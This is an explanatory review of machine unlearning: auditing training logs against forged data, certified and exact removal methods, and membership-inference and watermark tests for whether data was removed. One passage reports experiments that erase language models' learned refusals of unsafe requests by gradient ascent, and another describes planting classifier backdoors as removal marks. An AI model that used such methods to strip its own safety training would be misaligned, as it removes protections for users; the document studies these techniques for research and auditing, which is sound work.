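*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes the argument that an auditor with the original random seeds, software and hardware should get exactly the same weights, and so should treat any error as a sign of foul play. Known forging methods can't achieve zero error, so this auditor would detect them all. Abdullah X's replays matched their reference runs bit for bit, which shows that exact agreement is possible at least on a single chip.

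Suliman and colleagues think that zero tolerance is often unrealistic because the auditor may not have the original hardware. They therefore measured the ordinary noise that appears when someone repeats an honest training step. They trained four small models on tables, images and text, repeated each logged step ten times, and recorded the largest difference. The results for LeNet on MNIST were:

| How the auditor repeats the step | Largest error, approximately |
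|---|---|
| Same type of chip, deterministic settings | 0 |
| Same type of chip, ordinary settings | 0.00000001 |
| Different type of chip, ordinary settings | 0.0000001 |
| Different type of chip, deterministic settings | 0.000001 |
| Less precise numbers (float16) | 0.000009 |
| Still less precise numbers (bfloat16) | 0.00007 |

Deterministic settings make a chip add numbers in a fixed order, but that order can differ between chips. The less precise formats store each number in 16 bits instead of 32, which makes training faster but increases rounding errors. Batch size had little effect on the noise. The noise also didn't clearly increase with model size, although the largest of the four models had under 6 million weights.

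By this standard, an error of one in a million is large for LeNet if the auditor uses the same type of chip and ordinary settings, since it is about 100 times the noise. But it is no larger than the noise between two different chips under deterministic settings. An auditor therefore can't judge an error without knowing how the operator trained the model.

Suliman and colleagues then repeated the known forging methods and compared their errors with the noise. When every record in a batch had to be different, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest noise for models that used 32-bit or float16 numbers, and about 100 times for bfloat16. They conclude that an informed auditor would detect the known methods.

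#### When one record is hard to detect

The results were less clear when only one record in a batch was different. Depending on the record and the stage of training, the error ranged from close to the size of the noise to nearly 100,000 times the noise. Errors were closest to the noise with bfloat16 numbers and batches of 100, where some were about the same size and others were ten times larger.

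One record's contribution to a training step is the step size times the length of its gradient, divided by the batch size. With a step size of 0.01 and a gradient of length 1, this is 0.0001 in a batch of 100 and 0.000005 in a batch of 2,000. If the noise is 0.00007, as it was for LeNet with bfloat16 numbers, the contribution in the larger batch is well below it, so an auditor who has to allow for that much noise can't tell whether the record was in the batch.

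The gradient is also small for records that the model already predicts well. Suliman and colleagues found that the error was usually small for these records and much larger for those the model predicted badly, which are common early in training. This helps the auditor because training usually goes through the data several times, and a false log would have to pass at every appearance of the record, including the early ones. If it had an independent 50% chance of passing each time, it would pass at all of ten appearances about once in 1,000 attempts.

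Choosing the tolerance is still difficult. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor who measures noise of 0.00000001 on one type of chip and uses that as the tolerance. An honest operator who trained on another type could then fail the check, because the noise between the two types can be 100 times larger. If the auditor raises the tolerance to avoid false accusations, some false logs may pass. Chip makers also keep part of their software secret, which makes the noise harder to predict.

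### How rare are suitable substitutes?

The measurements apply to known methods, and a better one might leave smaller errors. Suliman and colleagues therefore asked whether two different batches can have exactly the same gradient. For fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, they prove that two different single records can't, if each record belongs to one category. (The proof needs the gradient at the first layer to be non-zero.)

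Batches of several records can match exactly. If each record has d numbers, the first hidden layer has d₁ units, and the batch has b records, there are infinitely many other batches with the same gradient whenever

db > d₁(d + b)

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. For a network with 100 units in its first hidden layer, the condition holds for batches of 115 images or more, which is a common batch size.

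These alternative batches may not contain real images, however. The proof allows pixels to take any value, including negative ones, but stored images use whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an auditor would immediately reject a batch with impossible values. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find matching batches that contain only valid images. They conjecture, but have not proved, that this may be computationally infeasible, so a better method could still overturn their reassuring conclusion.

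Dixit and colleagues approached the question by measuring how much of the space of possible records could substitute for a given one. For linear regression with d input values, they consider all records whose inputs lie within a distance R of zero and whose target is between −R and R. The proportion of this region with a gradient within ε of the original record's is at most

(d/(d − 1)) × ε/R²

With ten inputs, R = 1 and a tolerance of one in a million, the proportion is about 1.1 in a million. For small enough tolerances, it falls even faster, as ε^d. If the model has an intercept, like the c in y = wx + c, no other single record matches exactly.

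For a wider class of models, including many neural networks, they prove that the volume of suitable substitutes is at most a constant times ε^((d − r)/2). Here r is the largest number of independent directions in which a record can change while its gradient changes only slightly. Substitutes are more common when there are many such directions. The constant includes a factor of 24^d, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for an MNIST image. The bound is therefore useful for high-dimensional data only when the tolerance is extremely small or r is well below d.

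Dixit and colleagues infer that someone who picks records at random is very unlikely to find a substitute. A false log would have to contain unusual data, which auditors might detect by testing whether the listed batches look like normal samples. But the analysis has three important limits:

- It assumes that the original record has a non-zero gradient. This excludes the points on a perfect line once the model has found the line.
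- It converts volumes into probabilities by assuming that data are spread smoothly, so that the chance of drawing exactly the same record twice is zero. Real collections of web text contain many copies.
- It covers one training step at a time. Dixit and colleagues leave open whether an operator could allow a larger error at one step and correct it later.

The result for batches also agrees with the theorem of Thudi and colleagues. If only one record has to differ, its effect on the average shrinks as the batch grows, so in the limit any record would be close enough.

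### What the replies restore

Together, the replies make a checked log much stronger evidence than Thudi and colleagues' first experiment suggested. If an auditor repeats every step on the original type of hardware and gets exactly the same weights, no known method of forging explains the match. If the weights differ slightly at each step, the evidence is weaker, and it counts only if the auditor compares the differences with measured noise for that model, chip and number format, rather than with an arbitrary tolerance.

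Even a perfect match verifies only the run recorded in the log. The auditor also needs to know that this run started from random weights, because a starting model trained on the removed record could carry the record's influence into the final one. Repeating every step takes about as much computing as the training itself, which Suliman and colleagues note may be impossible for large models trained on web data.

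The replies all require the weights before and after a training step, as well as the batch that supposedly connects them. Someone who has only the finished model can't repeat any step, and measuring the final weights more precisely doesn't help. For example, the model that stores 2 could still have been trained on either {1, 2, 3} or {1, 3}.

No such check can tell exact duplicates apart. Suppose Alice and Bob each supply the same sentence, and the operator trains only on Alice's copy. Bob's copy would have produced exactly the same gradient at every step, so even an auditor who allowed no numerical error couldn't tell which copy the operator had used. Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a castle from toy bricks borrowed from friends. Suppose two friends lend identical bricks and only one is in the castle. If its owner asks for it back, the builder could hand over the other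 one and leave the castle unchanged.

The number of copies can change the result. The mean of 2, 2 and 5 is 3, but the mean of 2 and 5 is 3.5. An auditor who knows the rest of the data and the training procedure could therefore sometimes tell that the operator used the sentence twice. If the operator used it once, only records of where the text came from could show whether it was Alice's copy or Bob's.

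## Can mathematics certify removal without isolated parts?

A developer can also prove removal from a single model that learned from all its data together. The proof establishes a limit on how far the resulting model can differ from one produced by reference retraining. For some simple models the difference is zero, and for others it can be small enough that nobody could reliably tell the two apart. These are the best examples of proving removal without isolation, but the strongest proofs apply to models much simpler than today's neural networks.

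### What the certificate promises

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define **certified removal**. Let A be the training algorithm and M the procedure that removes a record x. The removal is certified at level ε if, for every dataset D, every record x in it and every set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) is in T) / P(A(D without x) is in T) ≤ e^ε

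The fraction divides the chance that the updated model falls in T by the chance that a retrained model does. The removal is exact when ε = 0, and the ratio can be at most about 1.105 when ε = 0.1. If an operator makes ten removals at ε = 0.1 and adds up the values of ε, the total is 1 and the ratio can reach about 2.72.

Suppose someone thinks the operator is equally likely to have removed Alice's record or never to have had it. With ε = 0.1, seeing the model can make them at most 52.5% sure of either possibility. With ε = 1, the limit is 73%.

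A looser version adds a small probability δ to the bound, as in differential privacy. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) also relaxes the definition, requiring the guarantee to hold for most datasets instead of all of them.

Updated weights can be very close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted record was in the training data, so the operator needs to hide the remaining error as well as make it small. Guo and colleagues give the example of a model in which each weight stays at zero unless its own particular record was in the training data. If a removal procedure leaves that weight at 0.001, anyone who looks at it can tell that the record was there.

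### Removing a record with one calculation

Guo and colleagues do this for linear models, whose predictions depend on a weighted sum of the inputs. Training finds the weights w that minimise

L(w) = Σᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖²

The first term is the total error on the n records. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

At the minimum, the gradient is zero. Deleting a record upsets this balance, because its contribution Δ no longer cancels out the rest. The operator restores the balance, at least approximately, with one step of Newton's method:

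new w = w + H⁻¹Δ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of L on the retained data, which describes how steeply the error curves in each direction.

In the earlier example, the pooled mean of 7 is the weight that minimises half the sum of squared differences from the six numbers, with no penalty. To remove the 8, the operator calculates Δ = 7 − 8 = −1. The curvature from the other five numbers is 5, so the new weight is 7 − 1/5 = 6.8, exactly the mean of those five. The step is exact for every least-squares model because the curvature of its loss is the same at every weight.

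In logistic regression, a common method for sorting things into two categories, the curvature changes as the weights move. The step therefore leaves a small gradient behind. If no input vector is longer than 1, Guo and colleagues prove that the length of this gradient is at most

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

where C limits the gradient from any one record's error and γ limits how quickly the curvature changes. For logistic regression, C = 1 and γ = 1/4. With a million records and λ = 0.01, the remaining gradient is at most about 0.01.

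#### Hiding the error, and when to retrain

To hide this remaining gradient, the developer adds a term b·w to the error before training, where b is a random vector. If the removal leaves a gradient u, the updated weights are exactly what retraining would have produced with b − u in place of b. If b has a wide enough distribution, b and b − u are almost equally likely, so an observer can't tell which the developer drew.

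The noise can hide only a limited total error. If each entry of b has standard deviation σ, the operator can accumulate remaining gradients up to

σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

With σ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, this budget is about 0.23. If every removal used the full 0.01 from the example above, the operator could make 22 removals before having to retrain from scratch with new noise.

In practice the budget lasts much longer, because the operator can calculate a tighter bound from the actual data. In a test on handwritten digits, this bound was several orders of magnitude lower than the worst case. Oddly shaped digits changed the model more and so were harder to remove than typical ones. Batching requests saves work in SISA, but here it can use up the budget faster. In the worst case, removing ten records in one step uses ten times as much of the budget as removing them one at a time.

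| Task | Time for one removal | Time to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Telling handwritten 3s from 8s | 0.04 seconds | 15.6 seconds |
| Classifying scenes (LSUN) | 0.48 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Judging film reviews (SST) | 0.07 seconds | 61.5 seconds |

The noise and the stronger penalty reduce accuracy. When Guo and colleagues allowed for more than 10,000 removals from a million LSUN images, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. The LSUN and film-review models were linear layers on top of large networks pretrained on public data, so their certificates cover only the data used to train the last layer.

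### Why the proof fails for ordinary deep networks

The proof requires L to be convex, meaning its graph is shaped like a bowl. The penalty makes the bowl curve upwards in every direction, so it has a single lowest point. Reference retraining always ends there, whatever the order of the records. The curvature also keeps the Newton step short, which is why λ² appears in the bound. A model with zero gradient must be the retrained model, because the gradient is zero only at the lowest point.

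Neural networks have no such guarantee. For example, the error (w² − 1)² has two valleys, at w = −1 and w = 1, with a hill between them at w = 0. The gradient is zero at all three points. If a record pushed the weight into the right-hand valley early in training, a Newton step after the record's removal would leave the weight there, even if training without the record would have ended in the left one. Near w = 0, where the curvature is negative, the step would move the weight towards the top of the hill.

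Size is another obstacle. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

### Exact removal by coupling two training runs

*Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (Ullah, Mai and colleagues, 2021) achieves exact removal without shards. The method relies on the fact that if one record hardly changes the distribution of models that training can produce, the existing model is usually also a fair sample from training without that record.

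In the earlier example, the final weight is 2 in 60% of runs with a certain record and in 40% of runs without it, and otherwise 3. To remove the record, the operator keeps the weight if it is 3. If it is 2, the operator keeps it with probability 2/3 and otherwise changes it to 3. The chance of ending with a 2 is then 60% × 2/3 = 40%, exactly as after retraining without the record, but the operator changes the weight in only 20% of cases.

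That 20% is the **total variation distance** between the two distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of results. Pairing the results of two runs in this way is called a coupling, and in any coupling the results differ with a probability at least as large as this distance. Ullah and colleagues call an algorithm ρ-TV-stable if adding or removing one record shifts its output distribution by a total variation distance of at most ρ.

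They apply the idea to gradient descent in two ways. In the simpler method, each of T training steps uses m of the n records, drawn at random, and the program saves a list of the draws. To remove a record, the operator finds the first step that used it and repeats the training from there. If no step used it, the model stays as it is. This is exact because a random batch that happens to lack the record has the same distribution as a batch drawn from the retained data.

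If training takes T steps, each using m records from a dataset of n, the chance of having to retrain is at most Tm/n. For 1,000 steps of 100 records from a dataset of a million, that is 10%. But that run draws only 100,000 records, at most a tenth of the data. If training made as many draws as there are records, the chance would be about 63%, and with five times as many it would be over 99%.

#### Keeping steps that used the record

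The second method adds random noise to every gradient, so a step that used the record could also have come from other data. The operator replaces the record in each batch with a random retained record and calculates how likely the same noisy step would have been. The operator always keeps a step that would have been at least as likely as before, and keeps one that would have been 90% as likely with 90% probability. At the first rejection, the operator replaces the noisy gradient with its mirror image about the midpoint between the old and new batches' gradients, then retrains from there.

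If every step passes, the operator keeps weights that the program calculated using the removed record. Their distribution is still exactly the same as under reference retraining, so the result is distributionally exact but not causally exact.

For smooth convex problems, Ullah and colleagues prove that the extra training error is at most of the order of

min{1/√(ρn), (√d/(ρn))^(4/5)}

where d is the number of weights and ρ is now the expected share of requests that lead to retraining. With a million records and ρ = 1%, this is about 0.01 for a model with 10,000 weights and 0.004 for one with 100, ignoring constants. Some loss is unavoidable, since they also prove that any ρ-TV-stable algorithm has an error of at least the order of 1/(ρn) on some problems.

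Removal remains exact for neural networks, although developers can judge their accuracy only by experiment. Like SISA's proof, this one assumes that people choose their deletion requests without looking at the model. Exact removal therefore requires neither shards nor convexity, but this method works best when each record has little effect on training.

### Certified removal for neural networks

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) offers a certificate that assumes nothing about the shape of the error function. The operator first shrinks the trained model's weights, if necessary, so that the weight vector's length is at most C₀. The operator then trains for T steps on the retained data, capping each gradient's length at C₁ and adding random noise to the weights at every step.

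To see why this works, imagine a second model that started without the removed data and goes through the same steps. The first limit means that the two models can't begin very far apart, and the second means that the gradients can't push them apart quickly. The noise gradually hides what separates them. With a step size of γ, the best number of steps is C₀/(γC₁), and the noise needs a variance of

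σ² = 36γC₀C₁ ln(1/δ)/ε²

Halving ε therefore requires four times the variance.

The certificate compares the result with what the same noisy procedure would produce starting from a model trained without the removed data, not with plain retraining. A procedure that replaced every model with random weights would also satisfy this definition, so the developer has to show separately that the updated model is still useful.

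Koloskova and colleagues tested networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. They removed a random 10% of the data, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, then trained normally on the retained data. The table shows how many passes through the data the larger network needed on CIFAR-10.

| Target accuracy | Retraining from scratch | Noisy steps with limited gradients, then ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 |
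| 40% | 18 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 23 |

The savings are real, but the networks are tiny, and 50% is a low accuracy for CIFAR-10. The saving was smaller when retraining the last layers of a larger pretrained network, which took 32 passes instead of 34 to reach 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

In one CIFAR-10 run, 30 noisy steps reduced accuracy to almost zero, but ordinary training then overtook retraining from scratch within about one pass through the data. Koloskova and colleagues think the model had kept useful information. But with the settings they report, a penalty halves the weights at each step, which would leave about a billionth of their original values after 30 steps. The faster recovery may therefore come more from a good random starting point than from anything the old model had learned.

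The problem gets worse with larger models. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on each of 20,000 weights has a typical length of about 35, while this run limited the weights to a length of 20. With 7 billion weights, the same noise would have a length of about 21,000. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes harder to use as the number of weights grows. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) is a later attempt to avoid the drop in accuracy.

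### Judging removal by what the system still stores

Changing what the operator has to match can also make certification easier. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) considers an attacker who breaks into a system after a removal and sees everything it stores, including the model and any saved records, but not training data the system has already discarded.

Suppose a developer picks 1,000 records at random from a million, trains on them and discards the rest. If asked to remove one of the 1,000, the developer retrains on the other 999. This isn't exact under the usual definition, because retraining from scratch would pick 1,000 records again. But nothing in the system now depends on the removed record. Under the **system-aware** definition, removal is exact if everything the system stores is distributed as if the system had been trained on a fixed subset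 of the original data, minus the removed records.

Lu and colleagues build such a system for linear models that choose between two categories. It goes through the records one at a time and keeps only those that differ enough from the ones already kept. This test doesn't use the labels, and removing one kept record never makes another unnecessary. The operator can therefore subtract the removed record's contribution from the model, much as in Cao and Yang's method, without choosing again which records to keep.

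They compared the system with SISA and retraining by removing 80,000 records, all with the same label, from the roughly 249,000 in the Purchase data.

| Method | Initial training | All removals | Data stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-aware | 186 seconds | 58 seconds | 13.1% |
| SISA | 30 seconds | 1,174 seconds | 100% |
| Retraining | 1,829 seconds | 579 seconds | 100% |

Its accuracy was similar to that of retraining. SISA was more accurate at first but fell behind as removals continued. The accuracy proof assumes that the chance of each label is a linear function of the inputs, and it covers only a limited number of removals from the stored subset. Storing more records raises that limit but weakens the bound on the error.

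The removed record can still affect which other records the system kept. Suppose Alice's record comes first and Bob's second, and the system discards Bob's if it is too similar to hers. Once the system removes Alice's record, the store is either empty or contains Bob's. If it is empty, someone who knows that Bob's record was in the original data can tell that Alice's was similar to it. Lu and colleagues argue that the stored subset never reveals more about removed records than the full retained data would, but this example contradicts that, because the full retained data would consist of Bob's record in either case.

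### Why the removed data alone is not enough

All these methods use the retained data, information saved during training, or both. Many popular methods for language models instead adjust the finished model using only gradients on the removed data, as gradient ascent does. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, call such methods local and show that they can't reliably match retraining when the model was trained in stages.

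A single weight is enough to see the problem. It starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each record in turn. An operator who wants to remove the 4 applies one step of gradient ascent, which moves the weight away from 4 by half the distance between them:

| Order of training | Weight after training | After one step away from 4 | Retraining on 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, then 4 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1 |

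The same step gives the right answer for one order and the wrong answer for the other. The gap between the two models grows from 0.5 to 0.75, and each further step would multiply it by 1.5. An operator who knew the order could adjust the step, but a method that uses only the finished weights and the removed record can't.

Yu and colleagues prove that this exponential growth also occurs in linear regression with more weights than records, when gradient ascent follows two stages of training. After enough steps, at most one of the two orders of the stages can give a model close to a given retrained one. The method fails even if retraining also depends on the order, because the gap between the two retrained models is fixed while the gap between the unlearned ones keeps growing.

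They then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets, changing only when the models learned to refuse unsafe requests. They tried to remove the refusal data with gradient ascent and two related methods. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the refusal data came first in training, but only 2.9 if it came last. For some models, the resulting change in accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. These experiments compare the unlearned models with one another and don't measure how far each was from a retrained model.

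Yu and colleagues exclude certified methods, methods that use the retained data, and methods that prepare for removal during training, so their result doesn't contradict the proofs above. In Guo and colleagues' method, for example, training order makes no difference because every order leads to the same lowest point.

### What the operator must still show

Like the proof for SISA, each certificate applies to a particular model only if the operator followed the stated procedure, and the finished weights don't show whether they did.

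With Guo and colleagues' method, someone has to establish that the developer drew the random vector b before training and that the operator stayed within the budget. An auditor could ask to see b, but anyone who has b, the retained data and the updated weights can calculate the remaining gradient that b was supposed to hide. With Koloskova and colleagues' method, the auditor needs evidence that the noise had the stated variance and that every step used only retained data.

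When one record has little effect, the methods of Ullah and colleagues correctly leave the model unchanged after most removal requests. If an operator checks the saved steps and they all pass, the operator keeps the model and publishes the same weights as one who ignored the request. Only evidence of the saved steps and the checks could distinguish the two operators.

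## How much can tests of a model's behaviour show about removal?

Data owners usually have to judge a removal by testing the model's answers, and researchers judge most approximate methods in the same way. These tests sometimes find leftover influence, but three problems make it hard to show that none is left:

- The retrained model that would serve as the comparison usually doesn't exist.
- A correct answer about removed data may come from what the model learned elsewhere.
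- A failed search for traces covers only the tests that someone tried.

### The missing comparison

The standard for successful unlearning is a model retrained without the removed data, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes retraining as computationally infeasible for modern language models. Evaluators therefore rely on substitutes, such as accuracy on questions about the removed data, and it is hard to know what score to expect. Liu asks how a language model should identify Joe Biden, if not as a politician. A retrained model might guess, infer the answer from other text, or give a wrong answer with high confidence. These plausible outcomes would produce very different measurements.

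A high score doesn't show that the data is still in the model. Chen and colleagues' retrained person re-identification model recognised most of the people whose photographs it had never been trained on. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with TOFU, a popular test set about 200 invented authors. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy also rose on the held-back questions, which were supposed to be unrelated. Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental patterns shared by the questions.

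### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a test catches 30% of records that an operator failed to remove, and wrongly flags 1% of those the operator did remove. Out of 1,000 requests, the operator carried out half:

| | Flagged | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| 500 records not removed | 150 | 350 |
| 500 records removed | 5 | 495 |

A flag is strong evidence here, since 150 of the 155 flagged records (97%) are still in the model. But 350 of the 845 clean results come from records that the operator never removed. If the odds were even before the test, a clean result still leaves about a 41% chance that the record was not removed.

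In general, let p be the chance beforehand that the record was not removed, t the share of unremoved records that the test catches, and f the share of removed records that it wrongly flags. After a clean result, the chance that the record was not removed is

p(1 − t) / (p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

With p = 50% and f = 1%, a test that catches 90% of unremoved records would reduce this chance to about 9%. Reducing it to 1% would require a test that catches 99%.

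Running more tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. If five independent tests like the one above all came back clean, the 41% would fall to about 15%. Repeating the same test on the same model would add nothing, and different tests may all miss a record that left only a faint trace. Xu and colleagues stress that agreement on a finite set of prompts can't establish exact removal.

### Membership inference

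The best-known behavioural test is membership inference, which estimates whether a given record was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced it for machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) and tried it on commercial services from Google and Amazon. The test works because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, a difference that Shokri and colleagues trained a second model to recognise.

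A stronger version, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), compares the model with many others:

1. The tester trains many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that some include the record and others don't.
2. The tester notes the probability q that each model gives to the record's correct answer, and converts it to the score ln(q/(1 − q)). This spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1.
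3. The tester fits one bell curve to the scores of models that included the record, and another to the scores of those that didn't.
4. The tester calculates which curve better explains the score of the model in question.

Suppose the first curve is centred on 4 and the second on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 97% scores about 3.5. This score is about 2.7 times as likely under the first curve as under the second, so even odds that the record was in the training data become a 73% chance.

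#### Why a positive result is weak proof

The 97% figure in the earlier example depends on knowing that the test wrongly flags only 1% of removed records. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can establish this rate for a large commercial model. To measure it, the tester would have to train the model repeatedly without the record and count the false alarms. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and they couldn't afford to train the model repeatedly.

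Researchers often check the test on other records instead, such as articles published after the model's training data ends. Those articles mention newer events, so the model's error on them may be higher for reasons unrelated to membership. Even a well-matched set of articles can mislead. Zhang and colleagues imagine that models trained without a certain article have a low error on it half the time, by luck, and a high error on every other unseen article. A test that flags low errors would then have a false-alarm rate of 50% for that article, but someone who checked the test on the other articles would estimate the rate as zero.

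Comparing a published text with unused drafts doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia articles about the books would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" than to the version with "Leo Osborne", even if it had never been trained on the books or every page of them had been exactly removed.

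*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership tests also frequently flag records that only resemble training records. If an operator removes one of two similar photographs, a test may still flag the removed one because the other remains.

#### Why a negative result is weak proof

LiRA needs so much training that researchers had rarely tried it on language models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models to test it on them. They attacked models with 10 million to about a billion weights, using 128 reference models for each size. In typical training, with one pass through the data, the probability that the attack ranked a random training record above a random unused one was always below 0.7. For the largest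 model it was 0.553, and guessing would give 0.5.

If the scores for training records and unused records follow bell curves of equal width, a ranking probability of 0.553 means that a test with a 1% false-alarm rate catches only about 1.6% of training records. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a record was still there would lower that estimate only to 49.8% if the test did not flag it.

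The attack was also unstable. Retraining the model with the data in a different order could reverse the attack's classification of many records. Hayes and colleagues found that only 713 of the 1,000 records the attack most strongly identified as training data for a model with 140 million weights had been used to train it.

Hayes and colleagues also calculated how many attempts it would take to make the model reproduce each of the 713 genuine training records. The easiest one would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. So if a data owner asks a model to complete her text and gets something else, she has learned little about whether the model trained on it.

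The attack works better on data that the model was trained on repeatedly or recently. For a model with 140 million weights, the ranking probability rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. Membership tests are therefore more informative about a small fine-tuning set that a developer used many times than about a web page that appeared once in pretraining.

A record can also be hard to detect even if it has not been removed. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) separates the privacy of removed records, meaning how well they resist detection, from whether the operator removed them. If the model barely learned a record, a membership test would not detect it even if the operator ignored the removal request.

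### The NeurIPS 2023 challenge

Researchers who can retrain a model many times can measure removal much more carefully. A public competition at the NeurIPS 2023 conference did this for a small model that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. Contestants had to remove some people's photographs in roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,121 teams took part.

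The organisers ran each entry 512 times on the same original model, using different random seeds, and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For each removed photograph, they recorded how confident every model was in the correct answer. They then looked for the rule that best separated the two groups of models, such as "above this level, the model is an unlearned one". If a rule mistakes a share a of the unlearned models for retrained ones, and a share b of the retrained models for unlearned ones, the estimated difference is

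ε = the larger of ln((1 − δ − a)/b) and ln((1 − δ − b)/a)

This is the ε of differential privacy, and δ is the small allowance in the same definition. If δ is negligible, a = 10% and b = 20%, then ε is about 2.08, and some outcome is eight times as likely under one procedure as under the other. A rule that does no better than a coin toss gives an ε of zero.

The organisers gave each photograph points that halved with every increase of 0.5 in ε. They averaged the points, then reduced the score if the model was less accurate than a retrained one on the retained photographs or on new ones. According to Liu, retrained models scored about 0.19, the winning entry about 0.12 and simple gradient ascent about 0.06. The winning entry did much better than gradient ascent, but its results were still distinguishable from retraining.

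The results also discredited a measure that takes less computation. Many papers report only the gap in accuracy on the removed data between an unlearned model and a retrained one, but Triantafillou and colleagues found that methods with similar gaps could have very different scores on their test. The retrained models still got 85.6% of the removed photographs right, so an operator who aimed for very low accuracy would have moved further from the correct result.

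This kind of evaluation can't serve as routine proof, because an operator who had trained even one of the 512 retrained models could publish that model instead. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that approximate unlearning loses its purpose if checking it takes more computation than retraining. That computation would be justified if one thorough evaluation could establish that a method works wherever people later use it. But when the organisers tried the leading entries on handwritten characters with little or no adjustment, only some still beat the older methods.

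### Tests tailored to each record

A weak test makes any unlearning method look good. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of testing whether a model had learned a record and then unlearned it. The usual way applies one rule to every record, while the alternative adapts LiRA to fit a separate rule for each record, using one set of models that unlearned the record and another set never trained on it.

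Suppose, for example, that models are 95% confident about a typical picture of a dog if they were never trained on it, and 97% if they were trained on it and then unlearned it. For an odd picture, the figures are 40% and 60%. A single threshold of 50% would flag the typical picture even if the model had never been trained on it, and a single threshold of 96% would clear the odd picture even if the model had been. Separate thresholds of 96% for the typical picture and 50% for the odd one would get both right.

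Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each unlearning method on 40 different sets of 200 pictures per classifier. Before unlearning, both tests identified training pictures with over 78% accuracy. After unlearning with the two best methods, the single-rule test's accuracy fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The tailored test still did better, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations had overestimated how much protection unlearning gives. They saw a similar difference between the tests with PaLM 2, a Google language model.

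Averages also hid how the effect varied between pictures. Unlearning made some of the removed pictures easier to identify. With two of the leading methods, more than half of the retained pictures became more exposed as well.

The tailored test is stronger evidence when it succeeds, but Hayes and colleagues say that it is difficult to design the best possible attack against every unlearning method. A clean result therefore does not rule out a better attack.

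### Marks that data owners plant in advance

A data owner can get a known false-alarm rate if she prepares before training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news publisher could hide a random number in the code of each article. After training, the publisher measures how likely the model finds this number compared with all the other numbers it could have picked. If there were N possible numbers and the publisher raises the alarm only when the real one is among the k most likely, the false-alarm rate is at most

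k/N

This holds for any model that doesn't depend on the number, because at most k of the N numbers can rank in the top k and the publisher chose one at random. With 1,000 possible numbers and an alarm for the top ten, the rate is at most 1%. The publisher doesn't need a retrained model or any knowledge of the other training data. But the number must be meaningless, so that nobody repeats it. If another website copies the article with the hidden number, the number may stay in the retained data after a correct removal.

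The formula doesn't give the test's **power**, which is how often it catches data that an operator kept. Power depends on how well the model learned the mark. In 2020, David Sommer and colleagues proposed a test for classifiers that accounts for both kinds of error. Each data owner adds a small pattern to some of her pictures and gives them a label of her choice, so that the model learns to link the pattern to that label. Security researchers call such a link a backdoor. After asking for removal, she sends the model new pictures with the pattern and counts how many get her label.

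Suppose there are ten categories and a model that never learned the pattern gives her label 10% of the time. If the pictures behave independently, the binomial distribution gives these results:

| Pictures sent | Chance of her label if the data is still there | Alarm if her label appears at least | False alarms | Unremoved data caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 4 times | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 30% | 4 times | 1.3% | 35% |
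| 50 | 30% | 11 times | 0.9% | 92% |

With the strong mark in the first row, a clean result would lower the chance that the data was still there from 50% to about 0.1%. This is far better than an ordinary membership test, and sending more pictures partly makes up for a weak mark. The calculation assumes that the 10% rate is right. If her pattern happens to resemble the category she chose, a model that never saw her data could test positive, and sending more pictures wouldn't help. Choosing the mark at random from a large set, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, limits that risk.

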